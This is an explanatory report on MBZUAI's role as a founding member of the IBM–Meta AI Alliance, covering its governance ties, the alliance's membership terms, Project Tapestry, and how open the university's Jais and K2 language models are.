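# MBZUAI as a founding member of the IBM–Meta AI Alliance

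## What did MBZUAI join in December 2023?

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE).

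### The university and its board

Abu Dhabi announced MBZUAI in October 2019 as the world's first graduate-level, research-based AI university, according to PR Newswire's *Abu Dhabi Announces the Establishment of the World's First Graduate Level AI* (2019). The World Economic Forum's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI)* describes it as part of the UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031. Eric Xing, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, has been president since January 2021. The state appoints the president through the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, on the nomination of the board of trustees, according to MBZUAI's *Leading with purpose*.

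The state appoints the board as well. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, reconstituted it by resolution in February 2025, according to MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). He also chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's largest AI company, and the nine trustees include its chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman. The new chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, sits on G42's board, runs the sovereign investor Mubadala and heads the agency that advises the UAE's president on policy, according to MBZUAI's *H.E. Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*. Two more trustees run Abu Dhabi's finance department and the secretariat of its Executive Council. Lisa Su was a surprising choice, as she is chief executive of the American chip company AMD, another founding member of the AI Alliance. Only Xing and Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts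 Institute of Technology come from universities.

AMD's Su joined MBZUAI's board fourteen months after the alliance launched, so the university's connection to AMD through Su does not date back to 2023. At the launch, the chairman was Sultan Al Jaber, the UAE's industry minister, who had chaired the board since 2019, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. Peng Xiao was already a trustee at that time, so the link to G42 is older than the alliance.

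### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

What the alliance promotes depends on what "open" means, and people use the word for different things. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

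Suppose a hospital in Abu Dhabi wants a model to summarise doctors' notes in Arabic. If the model is closed, the hospital sends the notes to the developer's servers and uses whatever version the developer offers. If it is open-weight, the hospital's engineers can run it on their own machines and train it further on local records. But if the model keeps misreading Gulf dialect, they cannot check how much of it was in the training text. With a fully open model they can check, and with enough computing power they can correct the data and retrain the model.

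Supporters of release argue that it spreads the technology's benefits and exposes the technology to scrutiny. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta defended the release of Llama, its family of downloadable models, on security grounds, arguing that the more people inspect a model, the more flaws they find and fix.

Google and OpenAI answered that developers need control over a model's weights to curb misuse. A developer can cut off a customer who abuses a closed service, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) summarised critics who thought, for the same reason, that an acceptable-use policy was not enough to curb misuse of a published model.

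Both camps had interests of their own. The companies with closed models cited competition as well as safety as reasons for keeping them closed, according to Weiss (2023) in a Fortune report, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*. Meta described Llama 2 as open source, although its licence restricted what users could do with it. One group of researchers called that description "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", as Lazzaro (2023) recalled on the day of the launch in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*.

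### The launch

The AI Alliance's launch statement ends its description of the members with a list of 57 names, IBM and Meta included. Eighteen are universities, among them Yale, Imperial College London and the University of Tokyo. The chip makers AMD, Intel and Cerebras are there, as are NASA, the physics laboratory CERN, the Linux Foundation and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. MBZUAI is the only institution on the list from an Arab country. The founders set out six objectives, which come to the following in plainer words:

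1. Build benchmarks and evaluation standards for AI systems, along with a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools.
2. Advance open foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks), including multilingual and scientific ones.
3. Strengthen the market for AI chips by getting more developers to contribute to and adopt the software those chips need.
4. Support AI skills and exploratory research around the world, with students and academics taking part.
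5. Produce educational material for the public and for policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI and on "precision regulation", a term the founders left undefined.
6. Start initiatives and hold events that encourage safe, open development.

None of the six objectives has a deadline, a budget or a named member responsible for it. The second is the natural fit for MBZUAI because the university had already helped build Jais, an Arabic and English model. The fifth gave the alliance a basis for joining debates about regulation from its first day.

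In December 2023, the founders had yet to set up the alliance's planned member-led working groups for each topic, its governing board, and a technical oversight committee that would set standards for projects. Members would start projects and run them autonomously, and others could join as they saw fit. Darío Gil, who then ran IBM's research laboratory, told Weiss that the details of governance were unsettled and might lead to a separate nonprofit. In the meantime, Axios reported, the alliance was relying on guidance from another body, the Partnership on AI, to keep open models from bad actors. A university could therefore join in December 2023 without yet knowing who would govern the alliance.

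MBZUAI could also join without agreeing on what "open" meant. When Lazzaro asked for the alliance's definition, Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, declined to give one. He wanted a working group to decide, and expected it to find "different levels of gradation" and perhaps draw up a framework for releasing models at each level. In the launch statement, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed shared tools and knowledge that would help members make progress "whether models are shared openly or not", which suggests that a company could belong to the alliance without ever releasing a model.

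Raghavan said that across the alliance, "we're talking about double-digit billion dollars of R&D capacity". This figure is the members' combined capacity and is not evidence of a common fund. Gil mentioned a firmer commitment of about $100 million from IBM to universities for AI research over five years, but that was IBM's own spending, and Weiss named no recipients.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia had not joined the alliance, as McKay pointed out in *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance*. In July 2023, the first four had announced their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, for the safe development of the most powerful models, according to PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development*. Gil complained to Weiss that a very small number of institutions had dominated the past year's conversation about AI. When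 asked which ones, he said "You know who" but named none of them.

So the alliance was partly a commercial counterweight, and MBZUAI joined one side of an industry rivalry as well as a research network. But the division was not perfectly clean, since Mistral, a French company that had released well-known open-weight models that autumn, was also missing from the list.

### What MBZUAI said, and what it left out

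Most of the launch statement consists of testimonials from members. Timothy Baldwin, then MBZUAI's acting provost, gave the university's. He said that the alliance's open ecosystem "mirrors our core values", and named scientific rigour, trust, ethics, transparency and responsibility. He called MBZUAI one of the founding members and said it was honoured to take part. He also mentioned the university's new institute for foundation models, which was to do academic research on models of language, images and biology.

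Baldwin promised no model, date or licence, and he did not commit staff, money or computing time to the alliance's projects. He also did not mention Jais, which the university and its partners had released three months earlier, though it would have been the obvious example.

Most of the other testimonials were as general as Baldwin's, but a few were specific. The head of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay hoped to contribute speech and language models for a wider range of languages and dialects. The Linux Foundation offered a neutral home for shared components, and the director of a university cloud in Massachusetts hoped that members would use it as a cheap platform for research. Baldwin's text contains no comparable detail. It shows that the university joined and approved of the alliance's principles, but it gives no measure for checking the university's conduct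 later.

The one concrete item, the new institute, did not result from the alliance. According to MBZUAI's *Innovation accelerated* (2023), the university announced the Institute of Foundation Models on 17 October 2023, seven weeks before the alliance launched. It planned to build "large-scale, reusable, and affordable AI models" there for fields such as healthcare and climate. In the same announcement, the university praised the openness of its earlier models but set no rule for releasing the institute's future ones.

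In its account of Xing's address on the university's year, the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's official press service, called MBZUAI the only UAE institution to become a founding member. The launch list supports this. It includes neither G42 nor the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi state laboratory that makes the Falcon models. The media office also described the alliance as "led by IBM" and did not mention Meta, although IBM and Meta had launched it jointly.

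### Earlier ties to the founders

IBM's relationship with the university was the most formal. On 17 January 2023 the two launched an AI Center of Excellence at an energy summit in Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2023). Joint teams were to work on foundation models that could help bring clean energy into use, and on software that handles Arabic dialects better. IBM also gave students and faculty access to its tools, courses and cloud accounts for teaching and non-commercial research. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said the centre would help deliver the UAE's national AI strategy. He launched the AI Alliance less than eleven months later.

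The university was also one of Meta's global partners, a group of around 50 organisations, for the release of Llama 2 in July 2023, according to MBZUAI's *Llama 2* (2023). Meta asked these partners for early feedback on the model. Xing had worked with researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and two other American universities on Vicuna, a chatbot they built by further training Meta's first Llama model.

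That same July, Meta (2023) collected signatures for a short statement supporting its "open innovation approach to AI". Xing signed it, as did Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI. People at IBM, AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, Together AI and Berkeley also signed, and all of these organizations were on the alliance's list five months later. The statement did not commit anyone to release anything, but it shows that MBZUAI's president and a UAE minister had publicly supported Meta's position on openness before the alliance existed.

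MBZUAI had already worked with Cerebras, an American AI chipmaker and fellow founding member. A joint team from MBZUAI and Inception, a G42 company, trained the Arabic language model Jais on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that G42 and Cerebras had developed, according to MBZUAI's *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model* (2023). The university and Cerebras also worked with the company Petuum on LLM360, a framework for releasing language models more transparently.

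IBM and Meta did not explain in the launch statement why they included MBZUAI. The university gave no reason either, and press reports at the time did not discuss it. MBZUAI was an easy choice because it had working relationships with both founders and with Cerebras, and its president had already endorsed Meta's position. It is not known whether the founders were looking for a Gulf member or the university asked to join.

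## What did membership require, and what has MBZUAI done?

No membership agreement from 2023 has been found, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what MBZUAI promised when it joined. The closest substitute is a handful of help pages the AI Alliance published in 2025, which describe what it looks for in new members and what it expects from existing ones.

### The published terms

An applicant should share the alliance's mission and show this through open source contributions, open innovation and open standards, according to the AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* It should also commit money, skilled people, software or computing power to significant projects. The alliance also wants members that add to its influence and its diversity, for instance in geography or type of organisation.

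These criteria are loosely worded. The alliance says "attractive" applicants "generally" meet them, and it states no minimum amount of money, staff or computing time.

Once inside, a member should take an active part in at least one focus area or project, or support the community in some other way, according to the AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?* There are six focus areas:

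1. Teaching people to work with AI, and early-stage research
2. Safety and trust
3. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), with tools and reusable designs for applications
4. A wider choice of hardware for AI
5. Openly released foundation models and the data to train them
6. Policy work and public advocacy

These areas largely follow the launch objectives, with AI agents as the main addition. Their working groups meet regularly, and the alliance expects members to take part.

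The group on open foundation models is the obvious one for MBZUAI to join, since MBZUAI builds such models. The AI Alliance's *Open Foundation Models and Data* lists the group's leaders as Sean Hughes of the software company ServiceNow, Christopher Nguyen of the industrial AI company Aitomatic, and Anthony Annunziata of IBM. It does not name ordinary members, so MBZUAI may well attend without any public record of it.

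### Two non-profits

In June 2025 the alliance, which by then had more than 180 members, incorporated as two American non-profits (AI Alliance, 2025). One, now called the AI Alliance Community, is a research and education charity, or 501(c)(3) under the US tax code. It supports scientific and open source projects and charges no fee, but expects members to contribute resources. The other is a trade association, or 501(c)(6), which promotes its members' common business interests and charges dues.

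The AI Alliance set those dues at between $1,250 a year for a company with fewer than 100 employees and $50,000 for one with 1,000 or more. "Anchor" members, who joined by invitation only, paid $75,000 and received a seat on the steering committee. The Association has since switched to platinum, gold, silver and start-up tiers. Its dues pay for policy work, including a publicity campaign and briefings for the US Congress, and American members cannot deduct the lobbying portion as a business expense. The AI Alliance explains the policy work by saying that the "other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open source models.

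It therefore matters whether MBZUAI, a public university in Abu Dhabi, belongs to the Community, where it would contribute time and expertise to research, or to the Association, where it would help pay for lobbying in Washington.

The public record does not show whether MBZUAI joined the Community or the Association, whose members automatically belong to the Community too. The Community is more likely, because it is free and built for research, while the Association's dues are aimed at commercial organisations. But the Association also admits "industry-aligned non-profits". Its page names ten members, and MBZUAI is not one of them, but this is weak evidence because all ten are well-known companies and the alliance has more than 200 members.

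MBZUAI has not appeared on the board of either the AI Alliance's Community or its Association. At the founding, IBM's Annunziata co-chaired both boards with a Meta representative whom the alliance did not name. The Community's other seats went to ETH Zurich, the web archive Common Crawl, the benchmarking body MLCommons and the data company BrightQuery, and the Association's went to ServiceNow and Aitomatic. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's seats as "To be announced", and by August the AI Alliance had removed them. By late November the Community's board had five members, none from IBM or Meta, according to the AI Alliance.

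The steering committee advises on the strategy and progress of projects. Its members come from 20 organisations, including universities, so a university could sit on it without paying an anchor member's dues. The alliance did not name the 20 when it announced the split. Hughes and Nguyen mention their seats in their official biographies, so ServiceNow and Aitomatic are two of them. MBZUAI could be among the other 18, but there is no public evidence that it is.

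### Members can keep their models closed

The published terms don't require members to release a model. A company could show its alignment by publishing software or helping to write a technical standard. At the launch, Nick Clegg of Meta had already allowed for members whose models are not "shared openly".

Meta is the best test of how far this freedom goes. In early August 2026 it launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights. Five days later it promised to publish them, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Patience, an analyst, thought Meta wanted its models to spread on hardware it does not control. On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models designed to run on a laptop, and a long essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" for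 helping foreign laboratories. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and comes under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Meta followed with a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and anyone can download it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. Meta released the weights and tools for tuning them, but no training data, so the model is open-weight but not fully open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) is a fair headline for the release.

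Three days before that release, Meta had launched a stronger series, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the company's most capable models. Customers use these models through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code. Meta therefore now publishes the weights of good models but serves its best ones from its own machines.

The Association's 2026 page still lists Meta, a co-founder, as a member even though it has launched closed models. The alliance's rules therefore cannot be why MBZUAI publishes its own models, and the university chose for itself how open to make Jais and K2.

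Membership does not commit MBZUAI to the alliance's political positions either. When the AI Alliance commented on draft US guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful models, it added that the content "is not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization". The comment uses phrases like "we are concerned", but those opinions can't be attributed to MBZUAI without a statement from the university itself.

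### How Project Tapestry works

MBZUAI's clearest activity inside the alliance concerns Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026) launched on 8 April 2026. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, joined as its chief science adviser. The aim is to let institutions in different countries train one powerful model together, although none of them could afford it alone and many cannot hand over their data. The design works in a cycle:

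1. The consortium starts with a shared base model.
2. Each partner receives a copy and trains it further on its own data and its own computers.
3. The partner sends back the changes in the model's weights and keeps the data at home.
4. A central team reviews the changes and merges the ones it accepts into the base model.
5. Every partner receives the improved base model, and the cycle starts again.

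Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50. Training in India moves it to 0.56, and training in Australia moves it to 0.52. The simplest way to merge the two results is to add the average of the changes, +0.06 and +0.02, to the original weight, which gives 0.54. The same thing happens to billions of weights at once, and neither country has seen the other's text.

IBM's Dean Wampler argued at the project's first planning workshop that averaging alone is not enough. A careless or hostile partner could send back changes that damage everyone's model, so he wanted a reviewable history that would let the central team undo any single contribution later.

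Partners can also adapt the base model to local law or language and control their own version. Nguyen, who helped organise the workshop, called the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should lose access because "somebody changed their business model or their strategy". He did not name a company, but Meta's changes of course in 2026 show why a government might worry.

A partner may keep all its data in-house, publish it, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, or use it only in a private version that the other partners never see.

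### MBZUAI in Paris

The workshop brought together about 30 researchers and institutional partners in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. The attendee list has 46 names, including people who joined online, and does not show who attended in person. Three of those listed are from MBZUAI: its president, Eric Xing, and the researchers Hector Liu and Guokan Shang. India's national AI programme, BharatGen, also had three, and few other organisations had as many.

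Liu spoke on the first day about provenance, the ability to trace a model's behaviour back to the data that produced it. If a ministry, for example, contributes documents and later discovers that it had no right to share them, deleting the files does not help, because the model has already learned from them. The developers need to know when the documents entered training and which checkpoints came before, so that they can return to a clean checkpoint and retrain. Liu argued that a government or community will need this ability if it has to audit a body of text or remove its influence.

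This contribution addressed a weakness in Tapestry's basic design. Partners see each other's weight changes but often not the data behind them, so faults are harder to trace than they would be in a single laboratory. The work also suits MBZUAI, which publishes checkpoints and training data for some of its models.

Liu also presented the university's next K2 models as a "possible reference point" for the consortium. They were to come in several sizes and share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes. A shared tokenizer makes it easier to train a small model to imitate a large one. The workshop ended without choosing a starting model, and Annunziata asked those present to name technical staff who could begin work and partners who could help with funding.

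### The first results, without MBZUAI

BharatGen responded publicly to that kind of request. In June 2026 the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen would anchor India's role in the project. No similar announcement about MBZUAI or the UAE is known.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports the first results, dated 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. When one site dropped out, the others kept training. But the sites had to merge their work often. With the same total amount of training, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse.

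Unequal hardware also caused trouble. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. MBZUAI might have the same problem if it joined with a supercomputer like the one used for Jais.

Another finding was that further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. This matters for building models that fit local cultures, because an Arabic model could give answers that match Gulf values on a questionnaire and still give users the same advice as before.

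The consortium named with these results is BharatGen, Monash University, Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, were joining for the next round, planned for September to November 2026. MBZUAI is in neither group, and K2 does not appear on the page. In October the AI Alliance reported expanded work with Vietnam and India.

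Being a founding member of the alliance did not automatically give MBZUAI a place in the Tapestry consortium, which all organisations join through a separate letter of intent. The public record does not show whether the university signed one without announcing it, is contributing through the project's open work groups, or decided to put its effort into K2.

### Has MBZUAI met the terms?

MBZUAI has probably met the requirement to support the alliance's mission, because it releases models that others can download and study, which is the kind of contribution the alliance asks for. It started doing this before the alliance existed, so membership doesn't explain all of this work. MBZUAI also met the alliance's wish for diversity at launch, as the only institution from an Arab country on the list of founding members.

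It is less clear whether MBZUAI has participated actively. The Paris workshop counts, since the university's president took part and a colleague gave a talk on a technical problem. The alliance's wording is loose enough that this meets the requirement for 2026. MBZUAI has no known named role in a working group or project during the 29 months between the launch and the workshop. It may have done little in that time, or its staff may have attended meetings that nobody wrote up.

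The expectation about resources cannot be checked, because neither the alliance nor the university has published a figure for any money, staff or computing time that MBZUAI gave to a joint project. K2 counts as a contribution of software only on a generous reading, since the university built it for its own programme and offers it to everyone, not just alliance members.

Tapestry may provide better evidence. Its partners planned to train a first small base model by the end of 2026, and much of the technical work is shared publicly on GitHub. If MBZUAI supplies code for tracing data, anyone will be able to see it there.

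## How open are the Jais and K2 models?

K2 is the more open of the two language model families MBZUAI works on. Anyone can download the weights of Jais, the Arabic and English family, but its developers have not released the training data. Most K2 models also come with their training data, code and checkpoints, though the newest, K2 Horizon, launched without some of them.

### Jais and the shortage of Arabic text

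MBZUAI, Cerebras and the G42 company Inception released the first Jais model, which has 13 billion parameters, in August 2023, more than three months before the AI Alliance launched. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a lack of good Arabic text as the team's main obstacle. English collections ran to two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at the time, but the team could gather only 55 billion in Arabic.

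To get more Arabic text, the Jais team machine-translated English Wikipedia articles and books, which brought the total to 72 billion tokens. It trained the model on that text 1.6 times, for an effective 116 billion tokens, and added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of code. The team chose this ratio of one part Arabic to two parts English and 0.4 parts code based on experiments with smaller models.

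The English and code helped because much of what a model learns is not tied to one language. A model that learns to follow an argument in English can use some of that skill in Arabic, and the team saw such transfer in both directions. The team also built a tokenizer that treats the two languages equally. The tokenizer in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, split the average Arabic word into about four pieces, while Jais's needed barely more than one, so Arabic takes much less computation to process.

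In the developers' own tests, Jais beat every existing open model in Arabic by a wide margin and kept up with English models of its size. The developers released the base model and a chat version under Apache 2.0. They described the training text source by source but did not publish it. Some of it would have been hard to publish, including Inception's in-house news collection and Books3, a set of books taken from a private file-sharing site.

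Larger versions followed, and the 2024 generation included models made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic. For Jais 2, the same three partners again trained the models from scratch. According to the technical paper, *Jais 2* (August 2026), it comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers had over 600 billion tokens of Arabic, eight times as much as in 2023, covering 17 dialects and Arabic typed in Latin letters. In their tests, Jais 2 scored higher than the other open models on two general Arabic benchmarks. They also tested it on poetry, cooking and dream interpretation.

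The paper's promise of "full openness of weights" is accurate. The licence allows commercial use, but the release does not include the training corpus. The Abu Dhabi hospital in the earlier example could run Jais 2 on its own machines but could not find out how much Gulf dialect the corpus contained.

### LLM360's stricter standard

The K2 models come from LLM360, the project that MBZUAI started with Cerebras and Petuum. LLM360 published its founding paper and two small models in December 2023, days after the alliance launched. Models take weeks or months to train, so the work must have begun before MBZUAI joined the alliance.

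Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives it most of its knowledge, mid-training adds more selective material such as long documents, and fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions. LLM360's idea is to publish what went into every stage. MBZUAI later wrote that a model "isn't truly open" unless the developer also ships:

- the full pre-training corpus, or at least its exact composition and the recipe for selecting it
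- any mid-training datasets
- the fine-tuning data
- training logs, settings and details of the infrastructure

This standard has a practical use. If a ministry trains an open model further on legal documents, the model may get better at law but worse at mathematics, because new training can overwrite old skills. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, which the ministry can only do if it has that data.

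The project's first large model was K2-65B, which has 65 billion parameters. It was released in 2024 and is now part of LLM360's *K2-V1* collection. LLM360 published the model's data, code and intermediate checkpoints under permissive terms, and reported that it outperformed Meta's Llama 2 70B with about a third less training computation.

MBZUAI announced its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in October 2023, but IFM dates its launch to May 2025. The institute has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, and its portfolio includes K2 and Jais. LLM360 has since moved its models and datasets to IFM's account on Hugging Face.

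### K2 Think and its critics

K2 Think, which MBZUAI and G42 released in September 2025, fell short of that standard. It is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The developers built it on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They published the data for their own stage of training but could not publish Qwen's training data, which Alibaba had kept private.

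They also presented K2 Think as a match for much larger models, especially in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this the same month in a post called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They found that some of the test problems were also in the training data. K2 Think's scores were also based on the best of three answers, chosen with help from a second model, while its rivals' scores were based on one answer each. Some of the rivals were older versions or ran on weaker settings. When the researchers compared the models on equal terms, K2 Think performed slightly worse than other models of similar size.

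The criticism weakens the performance claim, but it is also a good argument for openness. The researchers could look for test problems in the training data because that data was public, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial models.

IFM's later work avoids some of these faults. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical paper for the newest models, has a section on removing test questions from the training data. To compare base models, the team ran its own and its rivals' through the same public test program.

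### K2-V2, the "sovereign" base

K2-V2 replaced Qwen as the foundation. IFM trained the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) describes it as the strongest fully open model of its time, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and close to the much larger Qwen3-235B, again on the developers' own tests. IFM released the weights under Apache 2.0, together with the training history and the data for all three stages.

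K2-V2 was released in December 2025. LLM360's paper, *K2-V2*, dates from that month, and its listing shows the models and datasets on Hugging Face in the same month. Ibrahim (2026), in *MBZUAI to release first fully sovereign UAE AI model*, reported on 26 January 2026 that the model would come out the next day, but the January release was probably K2 Think V2, the reasoning model that IFM had rebuilt on K2-V2. Middle East AI News dates K2 Think V2 to January.

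Richard Morton, IFM's managing director, told Ibrahim that the rebuilt K2 Think was "100% sovereign". That is true of the weights, which IFM trained from scratch and can train again without Alibaba, but not of all the training data. A model from the French company Mistral generated about 950 billion words of the questions and answers used to pre-train K2-V2.

### K2 Horizon

IFM released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026. The smallest is for phones and similar devices, and the largest is for servers.

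The largest model uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters at a time, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, every parameter helps to process every token. Here, almost every layer contains 192 small sub-networks, or "experts":

1. A token reaches the layer, and a component called the router scores the experts for it.
2. The router picks the eight with the highest scores, and the others do nothing.
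3. Those eight process the token, along with one expert that runs every time.
4. The layer combines their results and passes them on. The next token may go to a different eight.

This saves computation but not memory. The router may select any expert, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded in memory, and the weights take up 758 gigabytes. The 7-billion-parameter model needs 18 gigabytes and can run on a good personal computer.

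IFM trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens, the largest on 15.1 trillion, and the smallest on about 5 trillion. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic, meaning other models generated them. IFM used Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS for the mathematics, so this family also depends on foreign models for part of its training data.

IFM did not check most of the synthetic text for correctness. *K2-Horizon* argues that a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid working, and that discarding such solutions would make the data less varied. This is a reasonable bet for pre-training, but it means users can't assume that the solutions in the published corpus are correct.

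On launch day the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the largest model, K2 Horizon 375B, 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was third with 62, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of the index in October, so these scores, from an earlier version, are not comparable with later ones.

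*K2-Horizon* reports that its model ranked first or second on most coding and agent tests against four open-weight models from the same period. The model was weakest on expert-level science.

### Did the training data arrive?

MBZUAI (2026) announced at the launch that every K2 Horizon model was "fully open, with weights, code, training data, and methodology". Eric Xing told Reuters the same and also listed intermediate checkpoints, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

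IFM's own download pages contradicted this. For the largest model, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* offered the final checkpoint but said that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". The page for the 36-billion-parameter model had the same wording. The 32-billion-parameter model was unfinished, and *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* offered a version from an earlier stage of training.

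Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon*, for the German site KIberblick, that a day after the launch the server refused access to both datasets linked from the model pages. Neither was among IFM's 17 public datasets. Cornelißen thought the datasets had been announced before they were delivered, but did not consider this fraud.

Some of the data may have been online under another name. A stored copy of IFM's *TxT360 v2*, the page for the web text, from 3 September shows readable samples. But a copy of IFM's *SFT-Reasoning* from the same day shows a description but no data files. IFM seems to have still been uploading data when it announced the release.

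By November, *K2-Horizon* listed and linked five pre-training datasets totaling 21.6 terabytes, including 159 gigabytes for the collection that had been empty. It also listed 380 checkpoints, 68 of them for the largest model, and final weights for the 32-billion-parameter model. Much of what was missing at launch had therefore appeared within about three months. These figures come from IFM's own inventory, and an outsider would need to download the full set to confirm them.

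The remaining gap is that IFM has published the programs that produced K2 Horizon's mid-training and fine-tuning data, but not the data itself. Users can rerun these programs, but the resulting text will be similar rather than identical, because the models that produce it generate words partly at random. K2 Horizon is therefore not quite fully open by the standard MBZUAI set out for K2-V2, which requires the datasets themselves. IFM's technical announcement allowed for this by promising training data "or" recipes, as Cornelißen noted, but the press release did not.

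The gap matters most to people who want to trace a model's behaviour to its source, as Hector Liu proposed doing for Project Tapestry. K2 Horizon learned much of its agentic behaviour in these later stages, and nobody outside IFM can see exactly what data it was trained on there.

Few users could retrain the largest model even with perfect data. By a common rule of thumb, its pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly two months on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The smallest model needs about one-eightieth as much computation, which a well-equipped university could manage.

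| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights and licence | Training data | Training code | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Described only | No | No |
| Jais 2 | Paper August 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | Yes, commercial use allowed | Described only | No | No |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
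| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Only MBZUAI's own stage, not Qwen's | Yes | No |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes, all stages | Yes | Yes |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Pre-training data; recipes for later stages | Yes | Yes, listed by November |

### Did membership make the models more open?

MBZUAI's openness probably did not result from joining the alliance. The university had published the weights of Jais before the alliance existed, and LLM360 was already under way when it joined. The later K2 releases continue LLM360, and K2 Horizon is more open than Muse Spark Open, the model from Meta, which co-founded the alliance.

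Jais is a better test of the alliance's influence than K2, because LLM360 had already committed K2 to openness. If membership pushed the university towards openness, Jais 2 should be more open than the first Jais. More than two and a half years after MBZUAI joined the alliance, Jais 2 still comes as weights without training data. MBZUAI's partners may explain this better than the alliance does, since the university develops Jais with a G42 company that has commercial reasons to keep a costly Arabic corpus to itself.

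Membership may still have encouraged people at the university in ways that a release wouldn't show. But the alliance benefits more clearly. Xing told Reuters that K2 Horizon should show policymakers that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive", which is close to what the alliance argues in Washington.

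## Does the alliance's case for open AI fit Gulf strategy?

The alliance's case fits Gulf strategy only in part. The AI Alliance and the UAE both favour open models, for some of the same practical reasons. But the alliance tells Washington that open models will keep America in the lead, while the UAE wants AI it can build and run itself. The UAE also invests heavily in companies whose best models are closed.

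### What the alliance tells Washington

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how the government should treat models whose weights anyone can download. It received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The alliance recommended basing regulation on independent research into "marginal risk" and weighing that risk against the benefits of wider access.

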